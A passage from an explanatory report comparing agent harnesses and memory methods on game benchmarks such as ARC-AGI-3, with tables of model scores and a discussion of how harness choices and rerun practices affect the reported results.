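| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings, but the gap between the adapter and the standard harness is at least 35 points at every setting. At maximum effort, the run also cost less with the adapter ($17,332) than with the standard harness ($26,098).

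Preserving private reasoning can't explain the whole gap. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping more of the ordinary conversation probably helped a lot. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because a model that doesn't reason privately does more of its thinking in visible notes, which that harness keeps.

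ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what a test should hold constant. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve each game. The model must decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed under those conditions. OpenAI, writing about Sol before Astra's release, argued that a test should use the settings developers use in real products. In its view, if a generic harness discards the model's reasoning, the test measures the harness as well as the model.

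Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The harness matters a great deal, but the title goes too far in dismissing the model's contribution. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's test, yet it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. The adapter preserves what a model has worked out, so the score still depends on what the model can work out.

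Both scores depend on the interface as well as the model, and which one is more useful depends on the comparison. The adapter is better for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing how well models manage with the same limited interface, though that interface can still favor some models because their training may have prepared them for it better.

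The choice changes which model comes first. In the December scores that Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but trails it when reasoning is preserved. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The adapter's scores are more informative about exploration. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, but 98.0% at the same effort when it could build on its earlier work. The lower score alone might suggest that it explores badly.

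### Raw histories and written lessons

An agent that plays the same game several times also needs to carry information from one attempt to the next. Li and colleagues compared six ways of doing this on *Learn2Play Bench*, the set of 20 text games with hidden rules, and tested each with three models. The table gives the average peak score, followed by the average score over all attempts.

| Method | What the next attempt receives | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
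|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 54.7 / 31.9 | 53.4 / 36.6 | 48.7 / 30.5 |
| Raw histories | Complete records of earlier attempts | 63.3 / 48.0 | 60.9 / 48.2 | 48.7 / 37.3 |
| Reflexion | Lessons the model wrote after each attempt | 61.6 / 40.4 | 64.8 / 48.8 | 53.5 / 34.4 |
| EvoTest | A rewritten prompt and a program that tracks the game's state | 62.4 / 48.0 | 66.1 / 51.3 | 47.5 / 31.8 |
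| ReasoningBank | Short reasoning lessons from successes and failures | 59.9 / 40.1 | 60.2 / 45.3 | 51.9 / 32.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Sequences of steps from successful attempts | 56.1 / 37.0 | 50.7 / 37.8 | 47.0 / 28.9 |

With Kimi K3, raw histories had the highest peak and tied with EvoTest for the highest average. Li and colleagues conclude that keeping the original evidence can work better than turning it into rules, because the agent can return to it when a rule proves wrong. But with Opus 5, EvoTest and Reflexion both did better than raw histories. With GPT-5 Mini, raw histories had the best average, but their peak was no higher than with no memory.

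One EvoTest run shows how a written lesson can mislead an agent. In the gem-making game GemForge, Opus 5 tried only one pair of gems, jade and opal, and got worthless slag. The prompt for its fifth attempt included a rule never to combine second-tier or third-tier gems. The rule excluded combinations Opus 5 had never tried, including one that would have worked.

But the false rule explains little of that run's poor result. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83, so it had stopped improving before the fifth attempt. Li and colleagues also caution that the case doesn't prove compressing experience caused the overall differences between methods. Despite this failure, EvoTest scored highest of the six methods with Opus 5.

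Keeping raw records doesn't prevent such mistakes either. In the GemForge run described earlier, Opus 5 also drew too broad a conclusion from its earlier attempts and decided never to combine third-tier gems, even though those attempts remained part of the ongoing OpenCode session.

Agent Workflow Memory did worst of the five methods that retained any information, and with Opus 5 its peak was lower than the peak with no memory. It learns only from successful attempts, so it has no record of what failed. That may encourage an agent to repeat a mediocre plan, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

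Kimi K3 peaked at 68.5 and Opus 5 at 74.5 in OpenCode, higher than with any of the six methods. OpenCode lets the model review earlier feedback, run calculations and check a plan whenever it chooses, while the other methods follow fixed steps. But GPT-5 Mini peaked at only 34.0 in OpenCode, well below its 48.7 with no memory, so the freedom to decide what to look up seems to help only models that use it well.

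### Finding information and remembering it

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published results from Task2Quiz, the test in which agents do tasks in a text-game house and then answer questions about it. They compared full history with three programs that store and retrieve memories. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share of quiz questions answered correctly.

| Model | Full history | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
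|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% / 52.4% | 39.3% / 46.2% | 51.3% / 51.7% | 42.9% / 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% / 54.3% | 43.3% / 52.4% | 54.5% / 52.4% | 45.5% / 54.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% / 58.6% | 18.3% / 55.0% | 27.7% / 56.6% | 18.3% / 60.3% |

With every model, the agent completed the most tasks when it could see the full history. A-MEM scored slightly higher on the quiz with DeepSeek and Qwen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the memory programs discard details the agent later needs, such as which door leads where.

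Their conclusion that gathering information is a larger bottleneck than retrieving it rests on the types of question agents got wrong. Agents did relatively well on the locations of objects, which they can often learn from one observation. They did worse on directions between rooms, which require combining several observations. They usually did worst on hidden properties, which they can discover only by interacting with an object.

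This is indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't vary exploration and memory separately. Also, Qwen3-32B had the highest quiz scores even though it completed the fewest tasks. A high score doesn't necessarily mean an agent learned more about the house, since "unanswerable" can be a correct answer. A clearer test would quiz several models on the same complete history, so that poor exploration couldn't explain their mistakes.

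The task results also suggest that memory matters a great deal. Replacing full history with Mem0 lowered GLM-4.6's success by 22 percentage points.

### A complete log that the agent can search

Summarizing an agent's history saves space but requires guessing what will matter later. PRO-LONG avoids that guess by saving everything to a text file outside the context window. After each action, it adds an entry with the action's number, the level, the score, the agent's short plan and the resulting board. The file can exceed 320,000 lines, but the agent reads only the parts it needs. For example, it can search for every score change and look at the action just before each one.

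Fox and colleagues, whose paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper track, compared this with the same coding agent without the log. Without the log, the agent could still write notes and run programs. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with up to 500 actions per game, the log raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. The average gain across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 was 18 percentage points.

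The log alone is not enough. The table shows how GPT-5.5's score changed as the researchers gave it more ways to use the log.

| Tools available with the log | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than the agent that had no log but could use all the other tools. Python made the largest difference. Better searching may not account for the whole gain, because an agent can also use Python to plan a route or analyze the current board.

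The agent with the log had little need for its own notes. When the researchers erased its other files after every call, its score hardly changed (40.7%), while the score of the agent without the log fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. The agent without the log had also used 59% of its tool calls to manage files, compared with 19% for the agent with the log.

The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, where the board shows most of what the player needs to know, the agent did well with or without the log.

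On NetHack, the log made little difference in an agent's first game but more in later ones. Over five games in the same dungeon, GPT-5.6's best progression averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%.

### Rules written as a program

A harness can also ask the model to turn its beliefs into a program that makes predictions. Schema, described by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, does this in a cycle:

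1. The model identifies the objects on the board and decides which of their properties to track.
2. It writes a function that takes a board and an action and predicts the next board.
3. A tool runs the function on the recorded steps and reports where the predictions are wrong.
4. The model corrects the function and tests it again.
5. A search tries sequences of actions inside the program, and the agent carries out a promising one in the real game.

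If f is the function, sₜ is the board at step t and aₜ is the action, the program passes when

f(sₜ, aₜ) = sₜ₊₁ for every recorded step t

Take the puzzle from *OdysseyArena* in which light 3 can be switched only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. Suppose the agent's program contains only the condition about light 2:

| Recorded step | Light 1 | Light 2 | Program's prediction for light 3 | Actual result |
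|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Off | Off | Doesn't switch | Didn't switch |
| 7 | Off | On | Switches | Switched |
| 12 | On | On | Switches | Didn't switch |

The program passes every test until step 12, when the mismatch forces a correction. An exact comparison catches contradictions that a language model can overlook in a long history, so the method is well suited to correcting stale beliefs. It helps less with premature commitment, because the program would have kept passing if the agent had never tried light 3 with light 1 on.

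PRO-LONG doesn't require the model to write such a program, but models often do. In a game called s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote one that replayed its recorded actions, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and helped it correct a rule. In m0r0, GPT-5.5 wrote a model of the maze and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves.

Fox and colleagues compared the two harnesses with a limit of 500 actions per game, keeping the better of up to two runs. Schema scored 84.4%, and PRO-LONG scored 82.1% with about a quarter as many tokens. The models differed, since Schema used Opus 4.8 for some games and PRO-LONG used only Fable 5. The small gap suggests that a strong model with a complete record and the ability to run code may not need to be told to write the rules as a program.

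### Scores from public games only

The highest scores from these specialized harnesses all come from the 25 public games, which developers can study while they build their systems.

| Harness | Model | Score | Games | How the score was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider adapter | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private | Best of six reasoning settings |
| OpenAI's two settings | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public only | Maximum reasoning effort |
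| PRO-LONG | GPT-5.5 | 41.2% | Public only | Average of five runs, 500 actions per game |
| PRO-LONG | Claude Fable 5 | 97.4% | Public only | Better of up to two runs, 2,000 actions per game |
| Schema | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 99.0% | Public only | Opus first, weak games rerun with Fable |
| Schema | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.4% | Public only | Weak games rerun with more reasoning |

Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, which raises the average even if second runs are no better on average than first runs. Suppose a system is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game, so a single run averages 80. Rerunning each 60 and keeping the higher score leaves only a quarter of the games at 60 and raises the average to 90.

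Two other systems have reached 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, built by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati. Tycho keeps one growing conversation per game and can have a second agent write and test a program. ARC Prize doesn't verify the public scores on that list.

The other is AVO, which NVIDIA (2026) ran with Claude Opus 5. It combines persistent memory with a supervisor that monitors the whole run and can intervene when progress stalls. NVIDIA describes the result as a rise from a 30% baseline to 100%. That baseline matches the 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private games. The baseline therefore appears to come from a different set of games than the 100%, and some of the rise is probably because the public games are easier. Running Opus 5 with and without AVO on the same games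 would show how much the memory and the supervisor added.
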